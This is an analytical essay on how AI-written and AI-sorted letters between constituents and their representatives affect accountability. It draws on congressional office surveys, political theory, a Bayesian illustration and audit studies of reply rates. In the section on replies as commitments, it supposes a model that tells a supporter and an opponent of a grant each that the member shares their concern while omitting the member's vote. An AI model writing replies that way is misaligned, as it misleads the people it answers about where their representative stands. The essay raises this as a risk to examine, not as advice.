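# AI-written letters and replies between constituents and their representatives, and what they do to accountability

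## How a letter to a representative is handled, and where AI enters

Constituent correspondence is the exchange of messages between elected representatives and the people who live in their districts. People write to ask the representative to vote a certain way, to object to something, or to get help with an official problem they cannot solve alone. For decades, a junior aide has usually written the reply, using a library of prepared letters. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, both sides have also had access to large language models, AI systems that write, sort and summarise text on request. Constituents use them to write letters, and aides use them to draft replies.

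AI may weaken accountability by making it harder to tell whether a constituent cared enough to write a letter and whether anyone read it before replying. How serious this is depends on how offices handled mail before AI, when representatives rarely read the letters themselves.

### One email, from the inbox to the mail report

In an invented example, a nurse on late shifts emails her member of the US House of Representatives because the last number 14 bus from the hospital will soon be at nine, an hour before she finishes. She asks the member to vote for a bill that would restore the federal grant that paid for the late service.

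Abernathy (2015), in *Legislative Correspondence Management Practices*, surveyed 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014 to trace the route such a message takes. The percentages are a rough guide, because they are more than a decade old and another 192 offices, which don't let staff answer outside surveys, refused to take part. Practice also varies a good deal, and one interviewee said, "There are 435 different ways it's done."

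The nurse's email goes automatically into the office's correspondence software, a database that a handful of vendors sell to Congress. On most members' websites, the contact form first requires a full ZIP code and rejects anyone whose code is outside the district. About a quarter of the offices had no such filter, so an aide had to remove or flag the outsiders by hand. Both checks rely on what the sender types, so anyone willing to enter a false address can get through, as political scientists have done in their experiments.

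A legislative correspondent (the junior aide who runs the mail) then logs the message under a few codes, often with an intern's help. In Abernathy's sample, 89% of offices recorded the issue, but only 65% always recorded which side the writer took. About half added a note when a message was personal or unusually good. The software can also group emails that share much of their text, which makes organised campaigns easy to spot. In LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, aides from 26 offices described log entries as brief as "Pro/Con H.R. X". Most of the office therefore sees the nurse's message only as part of a count on a bill. Her full message stays in the database, where any colleague could open it, though few have much reason to.

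To reply, the legislative correspondent looks in the office's library of approved letters. If it holds one on transit funding, the nurse gets that letter. If not, someone has to write one. The correspondent researched and drafted new replies in 90% of the offices that answered this question, and a legislative assistant, who covers a policy area, did so in 58%. The legislative director or the chief of staff typically approves the text. Among 99 offices, members sorted mail in none, drafted new replies in four, and approved new replies in 42. The reply goes out under the member's name. Some members sign every letter personally, while others have no contact with the mail beyond occasionally asking the correspondent a question.

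The nurse may never open the emailed reply. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonpartisan organisation that has worked with Congress since the 1970s, told a House committee in 2019 that, in a small preliminary sample, constituents opened fewer than 40% of such replies on average.

The last step is the mail report, the office's internal summary of how many people wrote about each issue and which side they took. Abernathy found that 92% of offices produced these reports, two-thirds of them weekly, but the reports often left out which side people took. Of the 84 offices that described the contents, only nine said they gave a breakdown for and against, though some others may include the position in the issue label. Forty-one listed just the top issues, commonly three or five, and fourteen gave only the total numbers of letters received and sent.

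Half of the offices with a report sent it to the member, and 78% sent it to the chief of staff. Twenty-one offices sometimes attached the text of actual letters, for instance because one was striking or because an aide wanted advice on how to answer it. So in perhaps half of these offices the representative looked over the week's report, and in fewer the representative also saw a few chosen letters. Abernathy concluded that in many of the offices only the most junior staff were likely to read what constituents wrote.

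### Policy mail, casework and form emails

A signal is an observable act from which others infer something they cannot see. Letters and replies are both signals, but how much people lose when the inference fails depends on the kind of mail.

The nurse's email is policy mail, which asks a representative to take a position or vote a certain way. The signals matter most in this kind of mail because both sides have so little else to go on. The nurse cannot see whether the member considered her argument, and even a vote for the bill would not show it, since the member might have voted that way anyway. The office can judge how much the late bus matters to her only from what she wrote and the effort she put into it.

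Suppose instead that she needs proof of disability to get a reduced fare, and the Social Security Administration has not answered her for three months. Her request for help is casework, which a caseworker takes up with the agency. She can judge the office by whether the proof arrives, so a reply in stock phrases does her little harm if the agency acts, but a misread date or a missed deadline could do a lot. In *Testimony Related to Strengthening Congressional Casework*, Meeker (2026), a former House caseworker, describes such help as the way individual Americans experience a government that responds to them. Casework can also reveal problems that only someone who sees many cases would notice. Roll Call's *Casework strained to a breaking point, report says* notes that in 2014 caseworkers documented patterns of misconduct at veterans' health facilities in Phoenix, where patients had died waiting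 for appointments.

British MPs do the same kind of work by writing to ministers or speaking to officials, though the limits of their job are different. The House of Commons Library advises that constituents should normally take local problems, such as refuse collection or street repairs, to the council first. Someone complaining about a single bus route would probably get the same advice.

A form email is a message whose text an advocacy group supplied and many people sent. The nurse's email would be one if she had sent it by clicking a button on a bus campaign's website. In a 2021 report, the Congressional Management Foundation said form campaigns made up 70% to 90% of the messages each senator and representative receives. Its 2019 testimony had said that associations and nonprofits facilitated 75% to 90% of messages to the House, a slightly different measure because some people rewrite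 the text before sending it. Only 3% of the congressional staff it surveyed thought such campaigns had "a lot" of influence on an undecided lawmaker. The sender composed nothing and gets a stock letter in return, so AI can hardly make the exchange less personal. The office can still count form emails, but the count is informative only while the office can tell a campaign from a crowd of people who each decided to write.

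### How much mail arrives

Firm counts of messages to representatives are scarce. Congress received 200,388,993 messages in 2004, four times as many as in 1995, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*. The House received about 109 million of them, nine-tenths over the internet. Staff numbers in members' personal offices did not change over the decade.

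In 2019 the Foundation estimated that the House received 25 to 35 million messages a year from constituents. This is much lower than the 2004 figure, but the two probably count different things. The 2004 figure appears to include all post and internet traffic, while the 2019 estimate draws partly on data from vendors of correspondence software. The 2019 estimate is also closer to what offices report. It works out to about 1,100 to 1,500 messages a week for each of the House's 441 offices, and the most common answer in Abernathy's survey was 1,000. Casework is a small share of these messages. In an informal 2024 survey reported by Roll Call, House offices opened on average between 10 and 51 new cases a week.

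The House of Commons has no central figure for how much mail MPs receive. Lilly explained in *Casework Crisis* (June 2026) that Parliament in effect treats MPs as 650 small businesses, and nobody sees it as their job to add up the mail. Individual offices give some idea of the volume. One aide recalled about 1,000 emails a month in the late 2010s and says her present office can get double that. Stephen Morgan, the MP for Portsmouth South, reported answering 21,142 enquiries and handling 11,000 cases in 2025. Policy and campaign messages tend to outnumber casework, as they do in Washington, but casework usually takes more work per message.

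In PoliticsHome's *MPs need more expert caseworkers to meet rising demands*, the Labour MP Terry Jermy gives a higher figure, saying that most MPs now get well over 200 emails a day, compared with 12 to 15 letters a week in the 1950s and 1960s. McLoughlin (2026) reports in *Parliamentary Estate* that Parliament received 828,242 postal items in 2025, about a quarter of them for the House of Lords. The rest comes to about 18 items per MP per week, only slightly more than Jermy's figure for letters in the earlier period, so on these numbers almost all the growth has been in email.

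Representatives pass some of this mail on to government. The Cabinet Office's *Data on responses to correspondence from MPs and Peers in 2025* counts 181,927 items that MPs and peers sent to government bodies that year, up 31% on 2024.

### Four places for a machine

The standard definition of AI-mediated communication dates from 2020, before ChatGPT was released. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Hancock, Naaman and Levy use the term for communication between people in which a computational agent acts on behalf of one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to serve that person's goals. They sort cases along several dimensions, including magnitude, which runs from correcting a spelling to producing the entire message, and autonomy, the degree to which the agent works without the sender's supervision. The agent may also serve the receiver instead of the sender.

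They leave out email filters and other classifiers because they think a definition that included them would be too broad to guide research. A legislative office needs the broader definition, even if the narrower one is reasonable for chat between friends, because the code on a message may be all that senior staff ever learn about it. AI-mediated correspondence therefore has to include letters or replies that an AI system wrote, changed, sorted or summarised on someone's behalf. Under this definition, AI can enter the nurse's correspondence about her bus at four points.

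She may use AI to write the letter, typing two lines about her shift into a chatbot and getting back four orderly paragraphs with the bill number in the right place. An aide can no longer tell from the letter's polish whether she spent an evening or a minute on it. But without the help she might have sent nothing. Neblo (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, surveyed 1,001 US adults, and among those who had not contacted their representatives, more than 47% said that doing so was too difficult or took too long. The bus campaign could also have a model write a different letter for each supporter. Software that groups emails by shared text might then fail to group them, and the office would log a thousand campaign letters as if they were unrelated.

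The office may use AI to sort and summarise mail. A model reads the nurse's email, codes it as transport and in favour, and adds a line to the mail report. This could improve on an intern's code if the line records that most of this week's writers on buses work nights, which an issue label would leave out. But the line could equally read "concerns about transit", which loses the nurse's shift as before, only faster. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Ward, 2025), testimony from the head of the House's in-house digital team, treats AI sorting of ordinary mail as a future use, though a pilot with 14 offices already categorises casework by agency and problem. Hansard's *Technology* (2025) records a complaint from the MP Chi Onwurah that Microsoft's Copilot kept offering to write emails to constituents when she wanted help managing her inbox.

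Offices took up AI sooner for drafting replies. It was already helping House offices draft form letters by December 2025, according to Ward, and the House had bought 6,000 Copilot licences that summer, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. A stock letter thanks the nurse for her views on transportation, but a model given her email can write a reply that mentions the number 14 and the shift that ends at ten, then states the member's position on the grant. Until recently, such details meant that a person, if only an intern, had read her message.

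It may still mean that, if the office practises human review, in which a person reads both the incoming message and the AI draft and can change the draft before it goes out. According to Hansard, guidance to MPs in the Commons asks for "a human in the loop", a looser phrase that also covers an aide who checks the draft for embarrassing errors without opening the nurse's email.

Finally, a chatbot on the member's website may answer her directly. She asks where the member stands on late buses and gets a reply in seconds. No aide has to see the question, and it never reaches the mail report unless the office logs the conversation and somebody looks at the log. Hancock and colleagues count such a bot as AI-mediated communication because it speaks for a particular politician, unlike Apple's Siri, which represents nobody. PoliticsHome notes that at least one British MP has built one. In Neblo's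 survey, only 21% expected a chatbot on a member's website to be an effective way to engage, the lowest rating of the eight methods listed.

At each of these points, AI takes over work that aides, interns or stock letters were already doing, or that advocacy groups were doing for constituents. It rarely replaces a representative who would otherwise have read the letter. The question is therefore how AI, compared with staff and templates, changes what each side can know about the other.

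## What accountability requires, and what a reply tells a constituent

The nurse cannot tell who read her email. How much that matters depends on what her representative owes her between elections, which political theorists disagree about. On some accounts, the exchange about the number 14 bus is a courtesy, because she can vote against the member at the next election whatever the reply contains. On others, a representative who neither listens nor explains between elections is barely accountable.

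### Explaining and facing consequences

Most definitions of accountability combine answerability, an office-holder's duty to explain and justify their conduct, with sanction, the power to punish or reward them. In *¿Qué es la rendición de cuentas?*, a reworked Spanish version of a 1999 essay, Schedler divides answerability into the duty to give people facts and the duty to give them reasons when they ask. Schedler considers a critical dialogue over several rounds central to accountability, because the first answer is often vague or unconvincing and people have to press for a better one. Schedler insists that this is more than a right of petition.

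Most correspondence falls short of that standard, with or without AI. A constituent who writes once and gets one letter back has done something close to petitioning. To hold the member to account in Schedler's sense, the nurse would have to write again, point out that the letter didn't address her question about the late service, and get an answer.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gives a definition that is easier to apply case by case. Accountability is a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Both the duty and the consequences can be informal, and bad publicity counts as a consequence. Propaganda and general information for the public don't count as accountability, so a stock letter that only lists the member's achievements on transport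 wouldn't either.

A single constituent may not qualify as a forum. She can ask questions and judge the answers, but each House member represents 747,184 people, according to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023), so her vote alone is little threat. Bovens allows for forums with little power to punish. Ombudsmen often cannot punish anyone, and they get results by exposing a failure to a body that can. The nurse could likewise hand an evasive letter to the bus campaign or a local reporter.

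Bovens also separates accountability, which looks back at what an official has done, from responsiveness (here, acting on what people want) and from consultation. By this standard, the nurse's email contributes to a consultation because it asks for a future vote. If the member votes against the bill and she writes again to ask why, she is demanding an account. Her first email can only do good if someone in the office takes in what she wrote about her shift. With the second, she needs a true explanation of the vote, and it matters less how closely anyone read her wording. Accountability and responsiveness are hard to separate in practice, as Bovens admits, because a member who expects to have to explain a vote may think harder before casting it.

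### What voters can do without letters

James Fearon's *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter from a 1999 book, gives a simpler definition that doesn't require explanation. One person is accountable to another if the first has an obligation to act on the second's behalf and the second can punish or reward the first for it. Under this definition, a member who never answered a letter would still be accountable as long as voters could remove that member from office.

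*Elections and Representation* (Manin, Przeworski and Stokes, 1999) discusses how elections alone might make governments act for the people. On the "mandate" view, voters choose between the policies candidates propose, while on the accountability view they judge the results afterwards. Neither view requires anyone to write to a representative. The nurse can look up how the member voted on the grant, and she'll see for herself when the last bus leaves.

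Fearon's subtitle contrasts sanctioning poor performance with selecting good types. Voters who sanction use the next election as a threat, so the member works to keep the seat, while voters who select treat the member's record as a clue to future behaviour. The two can conflict because a voter who looks ahead will back whichever candidate seems likely to do better. She won't carry out a threat against a lazy incumbent if the challenger looks worse, and the incumbent can work this out. Whether elections can still do both jobs depends on how politicians differ, though some economists have read Fearon as showing that they can't. If some politicians work hard without any threat, voting out those who slack both punishes bad behaviour and improves the pool.

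Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, study a model of this kind. "Good" politicians always exert effort, opportunists may shirk, and voters see how the incumbent performs before deciding whether to keep them. Good long-run results are always attainable. Where conditions favour incentives, effort lasts in some equilibria (stable patterns in which nobody gains by changing course alone), while some shirking persists in others. Otherwise, voters never fully discipline the opportunists, and good results depend on voters selecting good politicians.

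If elections work by threatening members with the loss of their seats, correspondence is a minor part of the job on which voters judge them. It can matter more if elections work by selecting the right people, because an attentive reply is a clue to what sort of person holds the seat. Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, argues that selection is efficient when representatives face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and have to act flexibly. If a candidate already wants what constituents want and has a verifiable reputation for honesty and competence, constituents can elect that person and put relatively little effort into monitoring them. Mansbridge associates this model with narrative and deliberative accountability, in which representatives explain themselves and discuss their reasons with constituents.

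A reply helps voters judge how attentive a representative is only while a careless representative can't produce one as easily as a careful one. Voters in the model of Kartik and colleagues observe performance. But if every constituent gets an attentive-looking letter regardless of what the office did, voters can't choose representatives for their attentiveness, though they can still judge them by their votes and results. So correspondence has a small role even in the electoral view of accountability, and AI could undermine it.

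### Listening between elections

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argues in *Political Representation* that representing people means acting in their interest while remaining responsive to their wishes. Responsiveness here depends on what the representative does about those wishes, so a member could answer every email within an hour and still fail to represent constituents. Pitkin rules out both the independent expert who decides without regard to what people want and the messenger who only relays their wishes. She also treats representation as a feature of the whole political system, so one unread letter doesn't show that it has broken down.

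According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin holds that representatives must protect people's capacity to authorise them and hold them to account, while keeping their own capacity to act against people's wishes. The entry also points out that Pitkin never adequately specifies how to identify people's interests. Letters are one of the few places where a representative could learn what those interests are. An office that records only "transport, in favour" captures the nurse's wish for a vote for the bill but misses her interest in getting home from the hospital at ten at night, which the member might have served in another way, such as asking the hospital to run a shuttle.

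*Recursive Representation in the Representative System* (Mansbridge, 2017) goes further, setting out an ideal called recursive representation. In it, representatives and constituents each take in what the other says, revise their own views, respond, and then listen to the response. Mansbridge's lecture slides, *Listening to One's Constituents?* (2017), summarize the representative's part as listening, hearing, responding by changing or saying why not, and listening again. In the interview *Lend us your ears* (2017), Taylor asked Mansbridge why politicians seem so distant when they are so easy to contact. Mansbridge replied that what people call two-way communication usually consists of two one-way streams, with constituents making demands and representatives making claims. An email about a bus and a stock letter about transportation funding fit that description.

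Mansbridge expects recursive representation to make government more legitimate. *Recursive Representation* (2022) argues that governments increasingly have to coerce people to solve collective problems, and that people would have better grounds to accept this if representatives had engaged with them first. But Mansbridge calls the ideal aspirational and concedes that it may often cost too much. At present, it is mostly available to active, affluent donors at the national level and some constituents at the local level. The nurse has probably never had such a relationship with her member of Congress, so an AI-written letter can't take it away. But it could make one harder to start if neither she nor the office can tell whether the other is paying attention.

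### The argument that AI hollows out the reply

These theories supply the materials for a worry about AI-written replies, which runs as follows.

1. Accountability between elections requires representatives to take in what constituents say and to answer for their own positions.
2. A specific reply is a constituent's evidence that this has happened.
3. It is evidence because a specific reply was hard to write without reading the letter.
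4. AI removes that difficulty.

Conclusion: replies stop informing constituents about whether anyone read their letters, and offices have less reason to read them.

Someone who holds the purely electoral view will reject the argument at the start, because voters can remove a member who never listens, and for Fearon that is enough. The other theorists would accept at least half of the opening premise. Bovens thinks representatives should answer for their positions, but would classify taking in what people say as consultation. Pitkin thinks representatives should take in what people say, at least as far as they need to know people's wishes and interests. Only Mansbridge clearly requires both from the same exchange. The difference matters because AI threatens listening more than explanation. A machine-written letter can explain well why the member opposed the grant even if nobody read the email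 that prompted it.

The claim that a reply is the constituent's evidence holds up fairly well for policy mail, but not for casework, where she can judge by the result. The nurse has plenty of other evidence about the member, such as votes, speeches and local news, but hardly any about what happened to her own message. Constituents never open many of the replies, and those are evidence to no one, so it doesn't matter how AI affects their value as signals.

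The third premise needs more careful wording. For a reply to be informative, it has to be harder to produce when nobody has read the email than when somebody has. Effort alone isn't enough, because an office can send a letter on heavy paper with a wet-ink signature in reply to an email it ignored. But an aide who has read about the number 14 can mention it in ten seconds, while one who hasn't would need a lucky guess. This difference makes a specific reply a costly signal that somebody looked at the text, though not that they thought about it for long.

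AI removes the difference only if the office lets it, since under human review someone still reads the letter before the reply goes out. But the nature of the task used to guarantee that reading, and now it depends on an office rule that the nurse can't observe. Without outside evidence, such as a disclosure she has reason to trust, she can't tell whether the office follows the rule or dropped it in a busy week.

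### How much the nurse learns from a specific reply

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives an idea of how much she stands to lose. The numbers that follow are illustrative and come from no study. Suppose the nurse begins by thinking there is a 0.3 chance that someone in the office read her email through. If someone did, she gets a specific reply with probability 0.8. If nobody did, she gets one with probability 0.1, perhaps because an intern scanning for keywords happened to pick up the route number. When a specific reply arrives, her belief that someone read the email should become:

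(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

In a hypothetical batch of 100 such emails, someone reads 30, and 24 of those get a specific reply. Seven of the 70 unread emails also get one. So 24 of the 31 specific replies go to emails that someone read.

Now suppose the office uses AI that can write a specific reply to an unread email with probability 0.8. The office still sends 24 specific replies to emails that someone read, but it now also sends 56 to unread emails. Only 24 of the 80 specific replies, or 0.3, follow a reading, so getting one leaves the nurse's belief at 0.3, where it started. If AI also makes specific replies certain for the emails that aides do read, her belief rises only to 0.35.

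A stock letter also stops being informative. Before AI, it should have lowered her belief from 0.3 to about 0.09, since most stock letters went to people whose emails nobody had read. With both chances at 0.8, it leaves her belief at 0.3.

The damage can spread even if only some offices use AI in this way. If a quarter of offices do and the constituent can't tell which, the chance of a specific reply to an unread email is 0.275, the weighted average of 0.8 for those offices and 0.1 for the rest. The table assumes that offices with and without AI read the same share of their mail.

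| What the nurse receives | Chance if someone read her email | Chance if nobody did | Her belief that someone read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific reply, no office uses AI | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Specific reply, a quarter of offices use AI | 0.8 | 0.275 | 0.55 |
| Specific reply, half of offices use AI | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Specific reply, all offices use AI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.30 |

A conscientious office that still writes every reply by hand therefore loses credit because other offices use AI. The first quarter of offices to adopt AI weakens the signal a reply sends more than the last half does.

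This assumes that the nurse knows how common AI is. If she doesn't, her estimate will stay at 0.77 when the true figure is 0.3. The reply then misleads her, which is arguably worse than giving her no information.

This particularly affects people who distrust politicians. More than 40% of the Americans in Neblo's survey who had not contacted their representatives believed that members do not care about their concerns. With the original numbers, someone who thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that anyone will read their email would raise that estimate to 0.47 after getting a specific reply. Once all offices use AI, the same reply would leave the estimate at 0.1.

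### Staff and stock letters

Staff always wrote the replies, so the nurse loses nothing from the member when AI writes hers, but she does lose some of what she got from the office.

Suppose members personally read two of every 100 emails, again only an illustrative figure, and those emails get a specific reply 80% of the time. Before AI, 31 of every 100 emails got a specific reply, and on average 1.6 of those replies were to emails the member had read. A specific reply should therefore have raised the nurse's belief that the *member* read her email from 2% to about 5%. After AI, it leaves her belief at 2%. Anyone who took a thoughtful letter as a sign that the representative had been reading the mail was already mistaken, and AI removes the increase of about three percentage points that a specific reply used to justify.

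Stock letters were also weak evidence that anyone had read a constituent's email, so AI could not weaken them much. Suppose an office sends its prepared letter on transit to 80% of the bus emails that someone read through and to 70% of those that an intern merely coded. The prepared letter would raise the nurse's belief that someone read her email through from 0.3 to 0.33, and AI could remove at most that 0.03 increase. Since Abernathy's aides described looking in the library before writing anything new, many offices were probably closer to this case than to the one in the table. The loss falls mainly on people who used to get individual replies from an aide, who may be those whose letters were too unusual or personal for any prepared text. How representatives' offices handled such letters before AI is a question for the field experiments.

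One advantage of stock letters over machine-written ones is that constituents can recognize them. A constituent who gets three paragraphs on the importance of infrastructure is unlikely to believe that the member thought about her bus, but she may well believe it if an AI reply mentions the end of her shift. AI can therefore mislead constituents about the member's attention, even in an office whose stock letters told them almost nothing about it. But the nurse may also get a more useful letter, one that answers what she asked about the grant. That is a gain in answerability even if she learns nothing about who read her email.

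### Reading, counting and weighing

In this argument, it is easy to confuse three kinds of attention that the nurse's email may receive. A member of staff may read it. The office may count it, adding one to the tally of people who favour the bill. The representative may weigh it, treating what the nurse wrote as a reason when deciding how to vote, even if other reasons outweigh it.

Any of these can happen without the others. Software can count an email that nobody reads. An aide can read one carefully but forget to log which side the writer took. The member can weigh the nurse's point without seeing her email, if an aide mentions at a meeting that hospital workers are losing their bus home. The member can also glance over an email and sign the reply without considering the writer's point.

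A specific reply used to be decent evidence that a member of staff had read the email. It was weaker evidence that the office had counted the email, and almost no evidence that the office had weighed what it said. The Bayesian example therefore shows a loss of evidence about reading. People who fear for representation usually care about weighing, and constituents already had very little evidence about that.

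AI could also change how well representatives understand their constituents, for better in some ways and worse in others. A classifier that codes every message might count views more accurately than an intern who codes most of them. A good count does much to meet Pitkin's demand that representatives know people's wishes. It helps much less with knowing their interests, which often lie in details no category covers and are hard to identify without a human reader or a very good summary. Neblo told the House that text analysis can bring out trends across thousands of messages, but that only two-way communication between officials and constituents can reliably turn those trends into legitimate action.

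Mansbridge's test is whether the member weighs what a constituent says, and a reply would show this if the member changed position or explained why not. A model given the nurse's email and the member's voting record can write a plausible explanation that the member never considered. Aides have surely done the same, and Schedler treats evasions and untruths as a normal part of accountability, which is why people have to keep asking. But when a constituent pressed for a second answer, an aide with no approved text used to have to find out what the member thought, or ask a colleague who knew. If the model answers the follow-up as well, the nurse can exchange five emails with the office and still be no closer to learning the member's actual reasons.

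### The reply as a commitment

The most persuasive defence of AI-written replies is that a letter sent in the member's name commits the member, whoever drafted it. If it says that the member will vote for the grant, the nurse can keep it, compare it with the vote and complain if they differ. Politicians have long been bound by promises that speechwriters drafted. On this view, using AI does not change answerability, because that depends on what the letter states and who takes responsibility for it.

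This is largely correct for answerability in Bovens's sense, where the member has to explain and justify a position, the constituent judges the explanation, and the member may face consequences. A clear letter drafted by a machine serves answerability better than a vague one written by a person. According to Neblo, citizens who still disagree with a decision trust a member more for explaining it.

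But a commitment needs a definite text that people can check, and prepared letters provided one. Senior staff approved one text, and everyone who wrote about transit got the same one. The nurse could compare hers with a neighbour's, and a reporter who obtained a single copy knew what the member was telling the district. An office could always keep one letter for supporters of a bill and another for opponents, but each extra version took work and somebody had to approve it.

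With AI, each constituent can get a different reply. Suppose the reply to the nurse says the member shares her concern about night workers stranded after their shifts, while the reply to a retired accountant who opposed the grant says the member shares his concern about federal money going to half-empty buses. Both statements may be true, but neither letter mentions how the member will vote, and each reader comes away thinking the member is on their side. A model told to be warm and address the writer's concerns could produce these replies without anyone in the office planning it, and the chief of staff who approved one transit letter last year can't approve a thousand different ones.

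In the interview with Taylor, Mansbridge cited Donald Trump's own account of his speeches as an example of adjusting to an audience without listening in any useful sense. Trump said he repeated whatever the crowd liked and dropped whatever bored it. To the degree that this was true, Mansbridge said, Trump let his audience shape him more than he understood it. Everyone at a rally hears the same speech, but a constituent who receives a private letter never learns what other constituents were told, so inconsistencies can survive for years.

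So the objection holds for letters that state a position in words the member has approved and would repeat to anyone. An office could ensure this by fixing the paragraph on the vote and letting the model vary only the acknowledgement around it, or by publishing its position letters. If the model can change the position, or omit it for readers who wouldn't like it, the signature commits the member to very little. The member can also blame the software when a letter is wrong, though members could already blame a junior aide.

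### Whether offices would read less

The last step of the argument, that offices will have less reason to read, is a prediction about incentives. Suppose a specific reply earns an office goodwill *v*. On the earlier numbers, reading an email raised the chance of a specific reply from 0.1 to 0.8, so reading added 0.7*v* to the goodwill the office could expect. Once AI writes specific replies to unread emails as often as to read ones, reading adds nothing to that expected goodwill. When constituents later realise that a specific reply doesn't show that anyone read their email, *v* may shrink too.

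That removes one of several motives for reading mail. Offices also read it to find out what is going on in the district, to catch the constituent whose policy complaint is really a request for help, and to avoid sending something embarrassing. Some aides read it because they think they should. It also isn't clear that *v* was ever large, given how few people open their replies. AI won't take the goodwill motive away from an office that sent stock letters to nearly everyone, since that office evidently wasn't reading mail for that reason.

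An office might instead use the time its aides save on drafting to read twice as many emails, which would raise the chance that someone read the nurse's from 0.3 to 0.6. Her reply still wouldn't show that the office was reading more, because an office that had stopped reading altogether could send her the same one. She would have to learn about the change from some other source, and until she did, she would give the office no credit for it.

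Neblo wants AI to free up time for human attention, not replace it, and warned Congress that it won't address the core problems unless offices use that time well. The testimony proposes using it for Deliberative Town Halls, online forums in which a member discusses an issue with constituents. Members and staff who took part found them valuable, but offices lack the time and resources to hold them regularly. Of the constituents who took part, 94% called the forums very valuable for democracy and would do another. A member who answers questions live also gives constituents evidence of listening, which a letter no longer provides.

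The GovLab is more doubtful about how offices would use the time saved. Its article, which welcomed AI-drafted replies on the whole, notes the common assumption that members of Congress lack authentic interaction because they lack time and resources. The GovLab is unsure whether faster replies would make members more willing to absorb what people say and act on it. It also describes members as mainly concerned with communicating their accomplishments, and if that's right, they could just as well put the spare hours into newsletters. The objection about time therefore works for an office that wants to read its mail and can't keep up, but an office that regards the mail as a chore would have no particular reason to use the saved hours on the nurse's email.

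## What representatives did with messages before language models

How an office would use the time AI saves depends partly on how it treated mail when people did all the work. Since the late 2000s, political scientists have studied this by sending messages to legislators. Most counted replies, a few looked at whether the messages changed votes, and others asked officials what they thought their constituents wanted.

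### How often offices replied

An audit study is a field experiment in which researchers send officials messages that differ in one feature and compare how often they reply. To find out whether the nurse's name affects her chances of an answer, a researcher would write one email, sign half the copies with one name and half with another, and randomly assign each official one version. With enough officials, the two groups will be similar in party, workload and everything else, so a clear difference in reply rates has to come from the name. Each office receives only one version, so the results describe offices on average and can't show that any particular office discriminates.

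Butler and Broockman (2011), in *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?*, used this design on 4,859 state legislators in 44 US states. In October 2008 they sent each legislator a short email from either "Jake Mueller" or "DeShawn Jackson", asking whom to call about registering to vote. Almost all Americans named Jake are white, and almost all named DeShawn are black. Some emails also asked about voting in future Democratic primaries, some asked about Republican ones, and the rest named no party.

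Offices answered 56.5% of the emails. When the email named no party, they answered Jake 60.5% of the time and DeShawn 55.3% of the time. If the name made no difference, a gap that large would turn up in about four experiments out of a hundred. The average hides a sharp split by the legislator's own race:

| Legislators (emails naming no party) | Replied to DeShawn | Replied to Jake | Difference in percentage points |
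|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 54.3% | 61.2% | −6.8 |
| White Republicans | 59.3% | 66.9% | −7.6 |
| Minority Democrats | 45.9% | 29.4% | +16.5 |

The emails about primaries tested whether Republican legislators replied to DeShawn less often than to Jake because they guessed he was a Democrat, rather than because of his race. If party was the reason, the gap should have closed when he asked about Republican primaries. Among Republican legislators, it shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 4.8 when the email named a party, and that reduction could have been chance. Across both parties, Jake and DeShawn received replies at equal rates when the email named a party, because Democrats as a group then replied to DeShawn slightly more often. The five-point figure therefore applies only to emails that named no party.

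Dozens of similar experiments followed. *How Responsive are Political Elites?* (Costa, 2017) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 41 of them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Thirty-three took place in the United States, and 13 were unpublished. Officials answered 53% of messages on average, though the rate in individual experiments ranged from 19% to 79%. Seven of the experiments tested unelected officials such as local administrators, who tend to reply more, so the average for elected representatives alone is probably a little lower.

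Costa gives two estimates of the bias against senders from racial and ethnic minorities. They were 9.4 percentage points less likely to get a reply when compared with senders across experiments, and 4.6 points less likely when compared only with senders in the same experiment. The smaller estimate is safer because randomization took place within each experiment, and experiments that used minority names may have differed from the others in other ways. It is also close to what Butler and Broockman found. In one experiment on public housing officials, however, black senders' reply rate was 3.2 points higher than white senders'.

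Evidence that representatives answer mail to win votes is patchy. *It's All about Race* reports an experiment that separately varied the sender's race, whether the sender was an immigrant, and how likely the sender was to vote. Only race affected how often state legislators replied, with white senders getting the most replies. Broockman emailed 6,928 state legislators under a black alias, asking for help signing up for unemployment benefits, and varied whether the sender lived in the district or far from it. Black legislators were much more likely than others to answer even when the sender lived elsewhere and could not vote for them. According to an excerpt in Washington Monthly, McClendon found that politicians in South Africa favoured people of their own ethnic group over others who supported their party.

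Butler and Broockman's regressions show that legislators who were up for re-election replied 7 to 9 percentage points more often, a result they describe as expected. Costa cites their study, yet reports that none of the studies that checked found legislators replying more when they faced re-election. Offices seem to reply partly to win voters' goodwill, but that motive leaves much of what they do unexplained.

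These findings apply more to casework than to the nurse's email about the bus, because 34 of Costa's 41 experiments asked for a service. Researchers mostly avoided policy letters after an early experiment by Butler, Karpowitz and Pope found that offices answered them less often. In their abstract, which Washington Monthly quotes, the three attribute the difference to how offices are structured, which suggests that it comes more from routine than from a decision about each letter. Costa estimated the difference in two ways and got different results. Across experiments, service and policy messages were answered at almost the same rate, but within experiments, service requests were answered 25 percentage points more often, an estimate based on the few studies that sent both. The nurse's request for a vote may well have been less likely to get an answer than the 53% average, but nobody knows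 by how much.

### Whether staff or members discriminate

Audit studies measure replies from an email address, and Butler and Broockman acknowledge that anyone in the office may be writing them. An AI drafting system would mostly take over work from staff, so if the bias in replies comes from members who answer their own mail, software used by aides would have less of it to remove.

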